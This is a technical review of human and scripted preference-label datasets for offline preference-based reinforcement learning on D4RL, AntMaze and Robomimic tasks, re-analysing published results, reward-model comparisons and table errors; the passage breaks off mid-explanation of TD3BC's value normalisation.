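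For the attribute set, workers compared simulated walkers separately on five qualities: speed, stride, leg preference, torso height and resemblance to human movement. Its 4,000 queries can yield 20,000 comparisons, which researchers can use to study how people's standards conflict. Annotators didn't say which walker was better overall, so researchers have to decide how much each quality matters before they can train an ordinary reward model on the answers.

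### The 600 answers for ranked lists

Choi and colleagues link to their code but don't mention releasing the human answers from their ranked-list experiment, so anyone planning an experiment with those answers should first check that they are available.

In the scripted experiments with ranked lists, each answer produced about 11 labelled pairs, so 200 answers would become roughly 2,300 pairs, though the number could differ for a person who calls more clips equal. A file with only the final pairs would not show which ones the annotator had seen. Publishing the original sequence of answers would let others rebuild the lists, test a different sorting rule or look for contradictions.

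This experiment uses separate recordings from the button-press dataset in the main results. Choi and colleagues showed that wrong rewards fail on the main dataset, but they report no scores for wrong or true rewards on the new one. Readers therefore can't calculate what share of the gap in score between wrong and true rewards the human labels recovered.

### Which goal the ant should reach

In the AntMaze recordings, each episode has its own randomly chosen goal, whereas the standard test always uses the same goal. This mismatch affects both the expert and the crowd labels, and the DPPO team left the task out because of it. When the team used random goals in the test as well, the normalised score of IQL with the true reward on the medium-play dataset fell from 62.0 to 1.5.

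The labels can still be useful. If annotators saw the fixed test goal and preferred ants that approached it, their labels supply the information that the recordings lack. If they saw each recording's own goal, they may have preferred two ants for walking in opposite directions, and a reward model that isn't given the goal can't account for both preferences. The crowd instructions mention a red target and the expert instructions mention a goal location, but neither paper specifies which goal appeared. Anyone reusing the 14,200 AntMaze queries should replay some clips to check. A policy trained on the labels should then be tested on the goal that the annotators saw.

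### Loading the labels correctly

A small mistake in converting labels between formats can reverse a whole label set. In Kim and colleagues' notation, a label of 1 means the second clip is better and 0 means the first is. Yuan and colleagues store two numbers, and (1, 0) means the first clip is better. Software that keeps only the first number and interprets it in Kim and colleagues' notation will train the reward model to prefer the clips that people judged worse.

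Comparing the labels with the benchmark reward won't always reveal the mistake, because human and scripted labels often disagree anyway. It is safer to play ten queries with an obvious answer, such as a robot on its back versus one walking, and check the stored labels by eye.

The labels also have to be matched to the same version of the dataset they were collected on. Kim et al. and Yuan et al. both used version 2 of the locomotion and AntMaze datasets, and Yuan et al. used version 1 of Adroit. If a label file stores only the positions of clips within a dataset, those positions may point to different behaviour in another version, and they would be meaningless in Minari's regenerated datasets. A file that stores copies of the states and actions is more robust, although a newer simulator may still arrange the numbers in a state differently.

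Researchers can use the rewards in the original recordings to compute scripted labels for the same queries. This is the cleanest way to compare human and scripted teachers, because the clips and the number of labels stay the same.

Comparing expert labels with crowd labels is harder. Twelve datasets have both: four AntMaze, four hopper and walker2d, two halfcheetah and two pen datasets. But the two groups answered different queries. On locomotion and AntMaze, the experts saw 100 steps in three seconds, while the crowd saw 200 steps in about four. Cutting the crowd's clips in half wouldn't fix this, since a worker may have chosen a clip for something in the discarded half. Training on equal numbers of queries controls for the amount of preference data, but the instructions and clip lengths still differ.

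### Human and scripted labels in one paper

Papers that advertise learning from human preferences often base much of their evidence on labels generated by a program. The four sources above differ a lot in how much they do this.

| Source | Human labels | Scripted labels |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | all main benchmark results | separate comparison on the same datasets |
| DPPO team | all main control results | one extra experiment, reported as averages |
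| Yuan and colleagues | all benchmark families | alongside the human results |
| Choi and colleagues | one task | all other results |

Among later papers, Metz and colleagues (2025) used only scripted feedback, while *Residual Reward Models* (2025) and *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) include human answers. Those answers came from volunteers who could see the benchmark reward or from people who rated single clips, so they don't combine easily with the released sets.

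There are good reasons to use scripted labels alongside human ones. Choi and colleagues varied the number of answers from 50 to 2,000, reversed up to 30% of them and changed how often the scripted teacher answered "equal". A person can't make the last two changes on request, and paying people to label every combination would be expensive. But readers may credit the human labels with results that came from the scripted ones. Suppose a new method gains 7 points on each of eight tasks with scripted labels and loses 3 points on each of two tasks with human labels. The average over all ten tasks is a gain of 5 points, even though the method did worse on both tasks with human labels.

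To find out where the labels came from, a reader should check each results table separately:

1. Look in the appendix for a sentence about how the labels were made. Choi and colleagues' main results refer only to "preference feedbacks", and the appendix explains that the benchmark reward supplied them.

2. Check what the terms mean in that paper. Yuan and colleagues say that their scripted labels "can be considered as expert labels", which could mislead anyone who expects experts to be people. They also use "oracle" both for human experts' answers in the driving pilot and for policies trained on the benchmark reward.

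3. Check how many of the released labels the researchers used. The DPPO team took only 100 of the 500 human labels for walker2d-medium-replay, because they found that 100 were enough. Comparing their score with one from all 500 would mix the effect of the method with the effect of the budget.

4. Treat tests with artificial mistakes as scripted evidence. Reversing 30% of a program's answers at random doesn't turn them into human labels.

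### Choosing a set

For a first test of a new reward model, halfcheetah-medium-expert is a sensible choice because its scores clearly depend on the reward. It has 100 expert labels and 2,000 crowd labels, so researchers can also check whether the result depends on who gave the labels, as long as they keep the conflicting instructions in mind.

| Purpose | Labels to use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
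| Test a method with few, careful labels | expert labels for hopper-medium-replay | labellers were developing a method of their own |
| Measure the effect of more labels | crowd labels for locomotion | no record of who gave each answer |
| Learn manipulation from people's recordings | expert labels for Robomimic, multi-human | no published test with wrong rewards |
| Learn from images | crowd labels for Atari | instructions mostly repeat the game score |
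| Separate several qualities of movement | crowd attribute labels for walker | no overall preference |
| Study ranked lists | Choi and colleagues' answers, if obtainable | one person and one task |

None of the sets is suitable for measuring how consistent annotators are, because none has documented repeat answers. A researcher who wants to measure this would have to collect new answers to the existing queries under the original instructions.

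## Comparing expert labels with scripted labels

Kim and colleagues trained the same reward models separately on their own labels and on a script's labels for twelve datasets. On the locomotion tasks, their new transformer reward model led by a wide margin with human labels but came second of three with scripted labels, barely ahead of the MLP. If that result holds up, a researcher who tests only on scripted labels could pick the wrong method.

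### How the transformer reward model works

The Bradley-Terry formula scores each state and action alone and counts every step equally. The transformer reward model drops both assumptions. For a segment of $H$ steps, it works like this:

1. A linear layer turns each state and each action into a vector. A state and an action from the same step get the same position marker.
2. A transformer, the type of network behind GPT language models, reads these vectors in order and produces a summary $x_t$ of each step. Masking ensures that $x_t$ depends only on steps 1 to $t$.
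3. A last layer computes three things from each summary: a score $\hat r_t$, a "query" vector $q_t$ and a "key" vector $k_t$. Because the summary includes the history, so does the score.
4. The same layer compares all the queries with all the keys to get an importance weight for each step:

$$w_t = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{i=1}^{H} \frac{\exp\langle q_i, k_t\rangle}{\sum_{t'=1}^{H}\exp\langle q_i, k_{t'}\rangle}$$

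5. The weighted scores go into the preference formula, and training uses the usual cross-entropy loss:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{\exp \sum_t w_t^A \hat r_t^A}{\exp \sum_t w_t^A \hat r_t^A + \exp \sum_t w_t^B \hat r_t^B}$$

The last layer has no mask, so a step's weight can depend on later steps. For example, a stumble might only become important if the robot later falls.

This formula reduces to the standard one if the scores don't depend on the history and every weight is 1. The network's weights add up to 1 over a segment, so they can't all be 1. With equal weights, the network compares average scores instead of sums, but it can compensate by learning scores $H$ times as large.

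For example, suppose ant A walks well for two steps and flips over on the third, with scores of 3, 3 and −3. Ant B shuffles along and scores 0.5 at every step. With equal weights, A averages 1 and B averages 0.5, so the model gives A a 62% chance of winning. If A's weights are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, its weighted sum is −0.6 and its chance drops to 25%.

An MLP reward model could also learn to reject ant A by giving the flipped position a score of −6. But it can't score the same state and action differently depending on what came before. Kim and colleagues illustrate this with a hopper that had to do two backflips in one jump, where the number of rotations matters. They compared agents with transformer and MLP reward models, and after 300 human answers only the transformer agent could do it.

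Kim and colleagues don't use the importance weights to train the policy. To relabel the dataset, they give the model each step with the steps before it and keep only the score $\hat r_t$. In the example, ant A would get a total reward of 3 and ant B only 1.5, although the model predicts that people prefer B. This may matter little in practice, since an ant that stays on its back will keep getting low scores.

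In *Inverse Preference Learning*, Hejna and Sadigh (2023) point out another mismatch: the scores depend on history, but IQL assumes that rewards depend only on the current state and action. Kim and colleagues tried to address this by giving the policy the previous step's predicted reward as an extra input. With this change, the transformer's average fell from 83.7 to 76.9 on locomotion and from 49.4 to 37.8 on AntMaze. Kim and colleagues suspect that the drop occurred because IQL's settings were tuned for ordinary states.

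### Scores on both kinds of labels

The third reward model was a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, an older design for sequences. Like the transformer, it takes the preceding steps as input, but it weights them equally. The scripted teacher made no mistakes. For each combination of dataset, reward model and label source, Kim and colleagues trained the reward model and an IQL policy with eight random seeds.

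The table gives averages over four datasets in each domain, as normalised scores for AntMaze and locomotion and success rates for Robomimic. The results in every column, including those for human labels, come from the benchmark's own reward or success test.

| Domain | Oracle | MLP, scripted | MLP, expert | LSTM, scripted | LSTM, expert | Transformer, scripted | Transformer, expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
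| AntMaze | 58.79 | 26.31 | 20.16 | 38.97 | 24.29 | 50.00 | 49.35 |
| Locomotion | 84.37 | 79.60 | 62.43 | 85.56 | 70.98 | 80.10 | 83.72 |
| Robomimic | 78.56 | 77.31 | 72.81 | 73.37 | 68.69 | 77.63 | 74.68 |

The published AntMaze figures contain at least one mistake. On the medium-play dataset with scripted labels, the transformer and the LSTM have the same entry, 66.13 ± 3.36. With that entry, the transformer's average would be 50.47, but the printed average is 50.00. An entry of 64.25 would give the printed average, so someone probably copied the LSTM's result into the transformer's column. The MLP's printed average for scripted labels is also slightly off, since its four entries average 26.44. Neither error is large enough to change the conclusions.

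Kim and colleagues conclude that the two simpler models can handle scripted labels but not human ones. The AntMaze results give this only limited support. The transformer outscores the MLP there by 29 points with expert labels, but still by 24 points with scripted ones. A flawless script follows exactly the rule that the MLP assumes, so the way people judge clips can't be the main reason the MLP does poorly on AntMaze. Kim and colleagues suggest that the transformer uses the history to produce a better-shaped reward, which would help with either kind of label.

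The transformer's AntMaze average is almost unchanged because two large changes cancel out. With expert labels instead of scripted ones, its score rose from 23.1 to 42.4 on the large-play dataset and fell from 44.5 to 19.6 on large-diverse. On Robomimic, all three models score between 3 and 5 points lower with expert labels, and their order stays the same. The case for a change in ranking therefore depends on the locomotion results.

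### Two hopper datasets behind the new ranking

Here are the four locomotion results, with the scripted score first and the expert score second.

| Dataset | MLP | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium-replay | 62.8 → 11.6 | 72.3 → 57.9 | 94.2 → 84.5 |
| hopper-medium-expert | 80.0 → 57.8 | 86.0 → 38.6 | 39.1 → 69.0 |
| walker2d-medium-replay | 65.7 → 72.1 | 73.6 → 77.0 | 77.1 → 71.3 |
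| walker2d-medium-expert | 110.0 → 108.3 | 110.4 → 110.4 | 110.0 → 110.1 |

The MLP's average fell by 17.2 points, and hopper-medium-replay alone accounts for 12.8 of them. With expert labels, its score there has a mean of 11.6 and a standard deviation of 30.3 over eight runs. Hopper scores can't go far below zero, so one run must account for nearly the whole total. Most likely, it scored about 90 and the other seven scored close to zero. That looks more like unstable training than a model that learned human preferences poorly.

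Hopper-medium-expert is just as important for the transformer. The transformer's score on this dataset rises by 30 points with expert labels, and without that rise its locomotion average would have fallen. But the standard deviations are 29 and 34 points, so the standard error of the difference is about 16. Even the oracle policy varies widely on this dataset, scoring 73.6 ± 41.5.

The change goes the other way on walker2d-medium-replay, where switching from scripted to expert labels improves the MLP and the LSTM and moves the transformer from best of the three to worst. The differences are small, but they don't suggest that the simpler models generally do worse with human labels. The results on walker2d-medium-expert are inconclusive because IQL does almost as well there with no reward signal.

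Hejna and Sadigh provide the best check on the MLP's failure. They trained their own MLP reward model on the same expert labels, tuned it carefully, and used random sub-sections of each labelled clip to make the training examples more varied. Over five seeds, it scored 70.2 on hopper-medium-replay instead of 11.6. It averaged 87.8 on the four locomotion datasets, compared with 83.7 for the transformer, and 79.7 on the four Robomimic datasets, compared with 74.7.

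An MLP can therefore learn well from these human labels. The earlier result shows that one way of training an MLP, which had worked with scripted labels, failed on human ones, not that people's judgements require a transformer. Hejna and Sadigh didn't run their improved MLP on scripted labels for these datasets, so it is unknown whether the ranking would still change between label types with both models well tuned. They also left out AntMaze, where the transformer's lead was largest.

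### Three runs of the same experiment

Two other groups have since trained the transformer reward model with IQL on the locomotion labels, one for *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* and the other as a baseline in *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz, 2025). The table compares their scores with the original ones, listing the oracle first and the transformer second.

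| Dataset | Kim and colleagues | DPPO team | Rajaram and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium-replay | 83.1 / 84.5 | 100.5 / 59.7 | 92.3 / 74.5 |
| hopper-medium-expert | 73.6 / 69.0 | 84.1 / 67.8 | 80.8 / 89.6 |
| walker2d-medium-replay | 73.1 / 71.3 | 74.8 / 43.3 | 77.5 / 74.4 |
| walker2d-medium-expert | 107.8 / 110.1 | 107.5 / 109.8 | 107.6 / 109.7 |

On hopper-medium-replay, the transformer beats the oracle by 1 point in the original run but trails it by 41 points in the second and 18 in the third. The oracle's score varies by 17 points, even though it uses no preference labels. Some of the differences have known causes. The DPPO team used only 100 of the 500 labels on walker2d-medium-replay, and Rajaram and colleagues averaged scores over the seeds, smoothed them and reported the best point in training. But the spread is large enough that a 20-point difference between label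 sources in a single hopper experiment isn't convincing evidence that one source is better.

Rajaram and colleagues also reversed 10% of the human labels at random and retrained everything. The transformer's score on hopper-medium-replay rose from 74.5 to 86.3. Wrong labels are unlikely to have caused the improvement, so this is another sign of how noisy the dataset is.

The same researchers measured how well the transformer's per-step rewards, learned from the unaltered expert labels, correlate with the benchmark's. The correlation was 0.04 on hopper-medium-replay and −0.09 on hopper-medium-expert, compared with 0.34 and 0.50 on the two walker2d datasets. Policies trained on the nearly uncorrelated hopper rewards still scored 75 and 90. The learned rewards may track good hopping over longer stretches, or the scores may come mostly from the data and the algorithm's conservatism. In either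 case, a high hopper score is weak evidence that a reward model has learned what the labelers preferred.

### What people saw and the script missed

Kim and colleagues also plot the agreement between human and scripted labels for each task, and describe the disagreement as "quite high" on all of them. They use example clips to explain it. In one AntMaze pair, the script picked the flipped ant near the goal and the human rejected it. In another, only the human took into account which way the ant was heading. In a walker2d pair, the script didn't account for a robot falling.

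The walker2d example is less of a clash of values than it seems, because the benchmark reward also penalizes falling. A fall ends the episode, and the robot earns nothing afterwards, but the script doesn't count this loss because it comes after the clip has ended. Suppose steady walking earns 3 points a step, and a robot that is toppling forwards earns 4 points a step for the last 20 steps of the clip because it is moving faster. The script scores the toppling robot 20 points higher. If that robot then falls with 500 steps of the episode left, it misses out on the 1,500 points it would have earned by walking steadily. A person who marks it down is therefore predicting the benchmark reward better than the script does.

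This kind of disagreement would shrink if the script accounted for what happens after the clip, for example by comparing regret instead of the rewards inside the clip. The disagreement also suggests how human labels could lead to a higher benchmark score than scripted ones. A preference for an elegant gait over a fast one would still conflict with such a script, because the benchmark doesn't reward elegance. Kim and colleagues don't separate the two kinds of disagreement, so their agreement rates don't measure how often people wanted something that the benchmark leaves out.

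In the AntMaze example, the benchmark reward is zero everywhere except at the goal, so two ants that both end up short of the goal should tie. To pick the nearer ant, the script must have used a reward based on distance, but the paper describes only the sparse reward. The Robomimic tasks also have a sparse reward. If the script used it, most pairs of clips would tie, and a rule that always picks one segment would have to break the ties arbitrarily, which would account for some of the disagreement with the expert labels.

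People could also answer "equal", which this script never does, so every "equal" from a person counts as a mismatch, even if the two clips are equally good. A more useful comparison would leave out ties on both sides and report the agreement on the remaining queries, along with the number excluded.

### DPPO and the opposite result

If learning a reward from human answers is difficult, one option is to train a policy without one. DPPO, a two-stage method, trains the policy to act more like the preferred clips and less like the others.

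In DPPO's first stage, a transformer learns to predict which of two segments a person would prefer. It compares whole segments, so it doesn't have to divide credit among steps. Such a network can strongly favour one of two almost identical segments, so DPPO adds a smoothness penalty. During training, the network also compares a segment with a copy shifted by a few steps, and the penalty applies unless the predicted preference is close to 50–50.

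In the second stage, the trained predictor labels pairs of segments from the full dataset. The method measures how far a policy $\pi$ is from a segment $\sigma$ by comparing the action the policy would take in each recorded state with the recorded action, then averaging over the segment:

$$d(\pi, \sigma) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t} \mathbb{E}_{\tilde a \sim \pi(\cdot|s_t)} \big[\lVert \tilde a - a_t \rVert_2\big]$$

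If the predictor prefers $\sigma^0$ to $\sigma^1$, training tries to raise

$$s = \log \frac{\exp(-d(\pi,\sigma^0))}{\exp(-d(\pi,\sigma^0)) + \exp(-\lambda\, d(\pi,\sigma^1))}$$

where $\lambda$ is less than 1. Suppose the policy is at a distance of 0.4 from the preferred segment and 0.6 from the other. If $\lambda$ were 1, both distances could grow by 1 without changing $s$, so the policy could drift away from everything in the data at no cost. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the same drift lowers $s$ from −0.74 to −1.04.

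DPPO has no value function, the part of IQL or CQL that estimates future reward. It is in effect selective imitation. The DPPO paper used five seeds to compare it with the transformer reward model paired with either IQL or CQL. All the preference methods in this table learned from expert labels.

| Tasks | Transformer + CQL | Transformer + IQL | DPPO | Oracle, CQL | Oracle, IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
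| Locomotion (6 datasets) | 62.2 | 67.8 | 78.8 | 85.1 | 82.7 |
| Adroit pen (2) | 25.0 | 48.0 | 75.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| Kitchen (2) | 13.2 | 44.1 | 51.0 | 11.8 | 54.7 |

DPPO has the best average among the preference methods on all three, and it beats both oracles on the pen tasks. The DPPO paper suggests that value functions work poorly with the hand's 24-dimensional actions. That is plausible, but a method based on imitation would also have an advantage on human demonstrations. The experiment doesn't include DPPO with random labels, which would show how much the preferences contributed.

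DPPO's lead hasn't held up well. On the four hopper and walker2d datasets, Rajaram and colleagues got an average of 83.3 for DPPO, close to the original 85.0. But their transformer with IQL averaged 87.1, compared with the 70.2 that the DPPO team got. The order also reversed on Kitchen, where the transformer scored 56.4 and DPPO scored 42.0. All methods scored similarly on the pen tasks, except that DPPO did worse on pen-human.

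In a further test in the DPPO paper, adding the smoothness penalty to the transformer reward model had already narrowed the gap on Kitchen. The model's average with IQL rose from 44.1 to 49.4, 1.6 points below DPPO. Much of DPPO's original advantage on Kitchen may therefore have come from the penalty rather than from doing without a reward model. The two Kitchen datasets have identical entries in this test, 49.4 ± 5.2, so one of them may be a copying error.

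The DPPO team then repeated the comparison with scripted labels, which they regard as less realistic. DPPO and the transformer with IQL performed much as they had with expert labels, and DPPO stayed ahead on average. The transformer with CQL did far worse with scripted labels than with expert ones, whereas the MLP and the LSTM had lower averages with expert labels on locomotion.

The DPPO paper treats the drop as confirmation that human and scripted labels aren't interchangeable. The drop is also a reason to doubt that either kind is simply harder to learn from, because IQL and CQL used the same type of reward model and only CQL did worse. CQL also did well on locomotion with the benchmark's true reward, which is used to generate the scripted labels. The drop probably came from how CQL handled the learned rewards, perhaps their scale, and had little to do with which behaviour the labels favoured.

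### What labels by a method's authors can establish

Labels from researchers are good evidence of what is possible. With at most 1,000 answers per dataset, Kim and colleagues trained policies that came within 10 points of the oracle's average in all three domains, without giving the reward model any benchmark rewards. This is encouraging for anyone deciding whether a few hours of careful labelling could replace a hand-written reward, at least on datasets where the reward matters.

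The same labels are much weaker evidence about how people in general judge behaviour. The researchers who expected striking moments to dominate human judgement also wrote the labelling rules, which put falling and flipping ahead of distance, and then answered the queries. This made the labels likely to contain the pattern that the model was built to find, although the rules are sensible and nothing suggests that the researchers meant to favour their model. An independent labeller who didn't know the hypothesis would give a fairer test, and the crowd workers who later labelled some of the same datasets come closer to that.

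The eight seeds show how much the score changes when the networks start from different random values, but every run uses the same set of human labels. If the same researchers had labelled a second random sample of 500 pairs, the MLP might have done much better on hopper-medium-replay, or the transformer much worse. An error bar for "human labels" would have to include this variation between samples, which the published error bars omit.

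Kim and colleagues justify scoring their policies with the benchmark reward by saying that the labellers were experts who knew the tasks. Yet they also report that these experts often disagreed with a script that follows that reward. If the experts wanted something other than what the benchmark rewards, a policy that satisfied them could score lower. The experts also compared finished AntMaze policies by eye and preferred the transformer's, but this means the same people provided the labels and judged the results.

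An experiment could test whether random noise explains the MLP's failure with human labels. If people and the script disagree on 25% of a dataset's queries, for example, researchers could reverse a random 25% of the scripted answers, repeat this several times, and train each reward model on every version. If the MLP performs as badly as it did with the human labels, random noise is enough to explain its failure. If it performs well, the human answers must differ from the script in some systematic way that hurts its performance. Kim's group already has both sets of answers, so the experiment would require no new labels.

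## Comparing crowd labels with scripted labels

In the largest comparison of human and scripted labels on these benchmarks, Yuan and colleagues trained policies on both kinds of label for 24 D4RL datasets. With the most reliable algorithm, crowd labels did about as well on average as scripted ones. Most of the large differences in individual results disappeared when another group repeated the training, but one remained. In that case, anyone who chose a method by its scores with scripted labels would have been misled.

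### Average scores on 24 datasets

The datasets cover locomotion (nine), AntMaze (six) and Adroit (nine). For each one, Yuan and colleagues trained an MLP reward model and a transformer reward model on each kind of label. They then used the learned rewards with three offline algorithms:

- IQL learns values from recorded actions only, then imitates the actions that did better than expected.
- CQL lowers its value estimates for actions that are missing from the data.
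- TD3BC looks for actions with a high estimated value but pays a penalty for straying from the recorded ones.

They ran every combination with three random seeds. The table gives their average normalised scores, measured with the benchmark's own reward.

| Domain | Algorithm | Oracle | MLP, scripted | MLP, crowd | Transformer, scripted | Transformer, crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion | IQL | 81.63 | 73.7 | 73.29 | 69.9 | 69.09 |
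| Locomotion | CQL | 78.28 | 50.9 | 50.14 | 52.09 | 55.65 |
| Locomotion | TD3BC | 76.45 | 74.8 | 51.86 | 63.33 | 71.76 |
| AntMaze | IQL | 57.17 | 58.91 | 55.94 | 57.67 | 56.12 |
| AntMaze | CQL | 50.71 | 29.3 | 37.06 | 45.55 | 50.14 |
| AntMaze | TD3BC | 19.33 | 28.38 | 23.75 | 21.62 | 25.43 |
| Adroit | IQL | 59.43 | 53.46 | 49.33 | 55.39 | 54.08 |
| Adroit | CQL | 2.1 | 42.39 | 40.2 | 41.57 | 42.22 |
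| Adroit | TD3BC | 14.22 | 2.64 | 1.83 | 5.4 | 5.62 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that crowd labels are "competitive" with scripted ones in most environments, that the transformer is the better reward model for crowd labels, and that IQL is the most consistent algorithm.

### How close the crowd labels come

With IQL, all six averages are 0.4 to 4.1 points lower with crowd labels than with scripted ones. Across all three algorithms, crowd labels score higher in 7 of 18 comparisons, and six of those seven use the transformer.

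The 4.1-point loss on Adroit with an MLP comes almost entirely from one dataset, hammer-expert. The crowd-trained policies scored 91.2 there with a standard deviation of 62.3, so one of the three runs probably failed. Without hammer-expert, the averages are 44.2 for scripted labels and 44.1 for crowd labels.

Adroit is a weak test of labels. On four of its nine datasets (the human and cloned versions of door and hammer), every policy scores below 11, including the oracles. Three more contain expert behaviour, which an algorithm can imitate without a useful reward. Yuan and colleagues avoided expert data in their Atari experiments for this reason. On the remaining two datasets, the human and cloned versions of pen, crowd and scripted labels both average 64.2 with IQL and the transformer. With the MLP, crowd labels average 60.1 and scripted labels 55.0, but the standard deviations on individual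 datasets reach 29 points.

The expert datasets also have odd oracle scores. CQL policies trained with the true reward score about zero on all three, while those trained with an MLP reward learned from scripted labels score 138 on pen, 104 on door and 120 on hammer. The scripted labels come from the true reward and contain less information than it does, so better information can't explain a gain of more than 100 points. More likely, CQL failed to train properly on the raw reward, perhaps because of its scale (the MLP's outputs stay between −1 and 1), which makes these oracle scores a poor baseline for judging learned rewards.

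Halfcheetah-medium-expert is a much better test. IQL scored 70.8 there without a useful reward in the experiments by Li and colleagues, and it scores 94.7 with the true reward here. Crowd labels give 91.0 with the MLP and 92.2 with the transformer, which recovers 84% and 89% of the gap. Scripted labels recover 89% and 92% with the same two models. The 70.8 and 94.7 come from different experiments, so the percentages are rough, but they are good evidence that crowd labels can nearly replace the benchmark reward with IQL.

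### The reversal on hopper-medium-replay

On hopper-medium-replay, the crowd results seem to contradict the expert results about which reward model works better. With IQL and expert labels, Kim and colleagues got 11.56 with the MLP and 84.54 with the transformer. With IQL and crowd labels, Yuan and colleagues got 87.1 with the MLP and 22.65 with the transformer.

The experiments differ in nearly every respect:

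| | Kim and colleagues | Yuan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Labellers | the authors | crowd workers, filtered against expert answers |
| Queries | 500 | 2,000 |
| Steps per clip | 100 | 200 |
| MLP reward model | two layers, no limit on the output | three networks of three layers, output between −1 and 1 |
| Transformer training | batches of 256 | modified code, batches of 64 |
| IQL code | the original implementation | the CORL library |
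| Seeds | 8 | 3 |

*Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) reports, after discussions with Kim and colleagues, that a single user labelled at least the walker2d-medium-replay clips, following rules planned in advance. If the same user labelled the hopper clips, the comparison is between one expert's labels and a crowd's.

Still, other results rule out several explanations. An MLP can learn human preferences, since it scored 87.1 on crowd labels, and Hejna and Sadigh got 70.2 from the same expert labels with a better-tuned MLP. 500 queries and 100-step clips can also be enough, since the MLP of Kim and colleagues scored 62.8 with scripted labels under the same conditions. In the query-sampling test, an MLP scored 42.75 with only 100 crowd labels. The failure seems to have required both that set of labels and that way of training.

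The transformer's failure is stranger because its three runs had such similar scores (22.65 ± 0.8). The best check comes from *DPR* (2025), in which Pang, Wang and colleagues present a diffusion-based reward model. For baselines, they reran the MLP and the transformer with Uni-RLHF's released code and labels, using five seeds. On hopper-medium-replay with IQL and crowd labels, the transformer scored 88.77 ± 2.25 and the MLP 91.74 ± 1.58.

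The workers, queries and clip length were the same in both runs, so they can't explain why the transformer scored 22.65 in one and 88.77 in the other. Ordinary variation between policies probably didn't cause the 66-point gap either, because the spread within each experiment is tiny by comparison. A single bad reward model shared by all three original policies could have caused it, as could a setting that changed before the code's release. The gap may also be due to a recording mistake, but not a simple typing error in the final table, because the printed locomotion average includes the 22.65.

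With the repeated results in place of the two failures, there isn't much of a reversal left:

| Labels | MLP | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 70.2 ± 35.0 | 84.5 ± 4.1 |
| Crowd | 91.7 ± 1.6 | 88.8 ± 2.3 |

The MLP's average on expert labels has a standard error of about 16 points, so its 14-point deficit could easily be due to chance. There is no good reason from these results to think the choice between the two reward models depends on who labelled the clips.

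Relying on hopper-medium-replay alone is risky because the same human labels have produced scores more than 60 points apart on it. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses human labels only for this dataset and scripted labels everywhere else, so its evidence about human preferences comes from this dataset alone.

### Repeating the locomotion experiment

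Pang and colleagues repeated the experiments on all nine locomotion datasets with both kinds of label. Several of their printed averages don't match their individual scores. For example, they print 71.49 for IQL with a transformer and crowd labels, but the nine scores average 75.67. The last column below uses averages calculated from the individual scores. Each cell gives the scripted result, then the crowd result.

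| Reward model | Algorithm | Yuan and colleagues | Pang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | IQL | 73.7 → 73.3 | 73.3 → 72.4 |
| MLP | CQL | 50.9 → 50.1 | 55.3 → 52.4 |
| MLP | TD3BC | 74.8 → 51.9 | 72.6 → 45.9 |
| Transformer | IQL | 69.9 → 69.1 | 61.9 → 75.7 |
| Transformer | CQL | 52.1 → 55.7 | 59.7 → 57.0 |
| Transformer | TD3BC | 63.3 → 71.8 | 63.6 → 53.8 |

The MLP results agree well. With the transformer, every difference between crowd and scripted labels changes direction.

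Yuan and colleagues had pointed to improvements with CQL and TD3BC as a sign that people judge behaviour more flexibly than a shortsighted script. Three large gains from crowd labels account for most of the transformer's improvement in locomotion, and none of them recurred:

| Transformer result | Original, scripted → crowd | Repeated, scripted → crowd |
|---|---|---|
| CQL, hopper-medium-replay | 2.1 → 53.0 | 1.8 → 1.8 |
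| TD3BC, hopper-medium | 62.9 → 99.4 | 35.8 → 22.4 |
| TD3BC, walker2d-medium-replay | 24.3 → 61.9 | 37.4 → 33.8 |

The new 14-point gain for IQL with a transformer is similarly suspect. About 11 of those points come from two hopper datasets. On hopper-medium-expert, the transformer with scripted labels scored 109.2 in the original and 41.3 in the repeat.

For IQL with an MLP, crowd and scripted labels gave nearly equal averages, but two differences on individual datasets recurred in the repeat. On hopper-medium-replay, crowd labels scored 17 points higher than scripted ones in the original and 35 higher in the repeat. On hopper-medium-expert, they scored 13 and 27 points lower. One plausible reason is that many medium-replay clips show a hopper losing its balance, which scripted labels don't take into account. In medium-expert data, the main difference between two clips may be speed, which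 a script measures exactly but a person has to judge by eye. Neither group tested this explanation or stated whether the script answered the same queries as the crowd, so chance differences between the clips could have contributed.

Because both groups used the same crowd labels, their agreement shows only that a result survives retraining.

The repeat also helps identify copying errors in the original tables. Yuan and colleagues list the same walker2d oracle scores and standard deviations for IQL and TD3BC on all three datasets. Pang and colleagues list different TD3BC scores (82.7, 85.6 and 110.0), which fit the printed TD3BC average of 76.45. The duplicated scores would give 76.05, so someone probably pasted the IQL numbers into the TD3BC column. On hopper-medium-replay, the scripted transformer with IQL has the same entry as the TD3BC oracle, 64.42 ± 21.52, but the printed IQL average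 implies a score of about 59. Neither correction changes a conclusion, but small differences in these tables are weak evidence.

### When the algorithm decides which labels look better

Scripted labels are most clearly misleading for TD3BC with an MLP reward model. With scripted labels, it has the highest locomotion average of the six combinations of algorithm and reward model, at 74.8. With crowd labels, its average drops to 51.9, which is second to last. In the repeat, it falls from a close second to last place. Crowd labels gave lower scores on all nine datasets in the original and on eight of nine in the repeat, so a single failed run can't explain the drop.

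The drop is largest on walker2d, where the average over the three datasets fell from 93.1 to 49.3 in the original and from 93.8 to 46.0 in the repeat. The crowd labels for walker2d are still usable, since IQL with an MLP averaged 85.0 on them and 84.0 on scripted labels. The drop therefore comes from how TD3BC responds to the rewards that an MLP learns from the crowd labels.

Halfcheetah-medium-expert offers a hint about the cause. TD3BC's score with an MLP fell from 94.1 to 73.8 in the original and from 94.3 to 70.7 in the repeat. Plain copying scores 67.9 on this dataset, so TD3BC may have been doing little more than imitating the data. A badly placed zero point in the reward could cause this:

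1. TD3BC divides its value estimates by their average size before weighing them against the penalty for leaving the data.
2. Suppose it values two actions at 10 and 12. After the division, they differ by 18% of the average.
3. If an arbitrary constant in the learned reward raises both values by 100, the actions differ by only 1.8% of the average.
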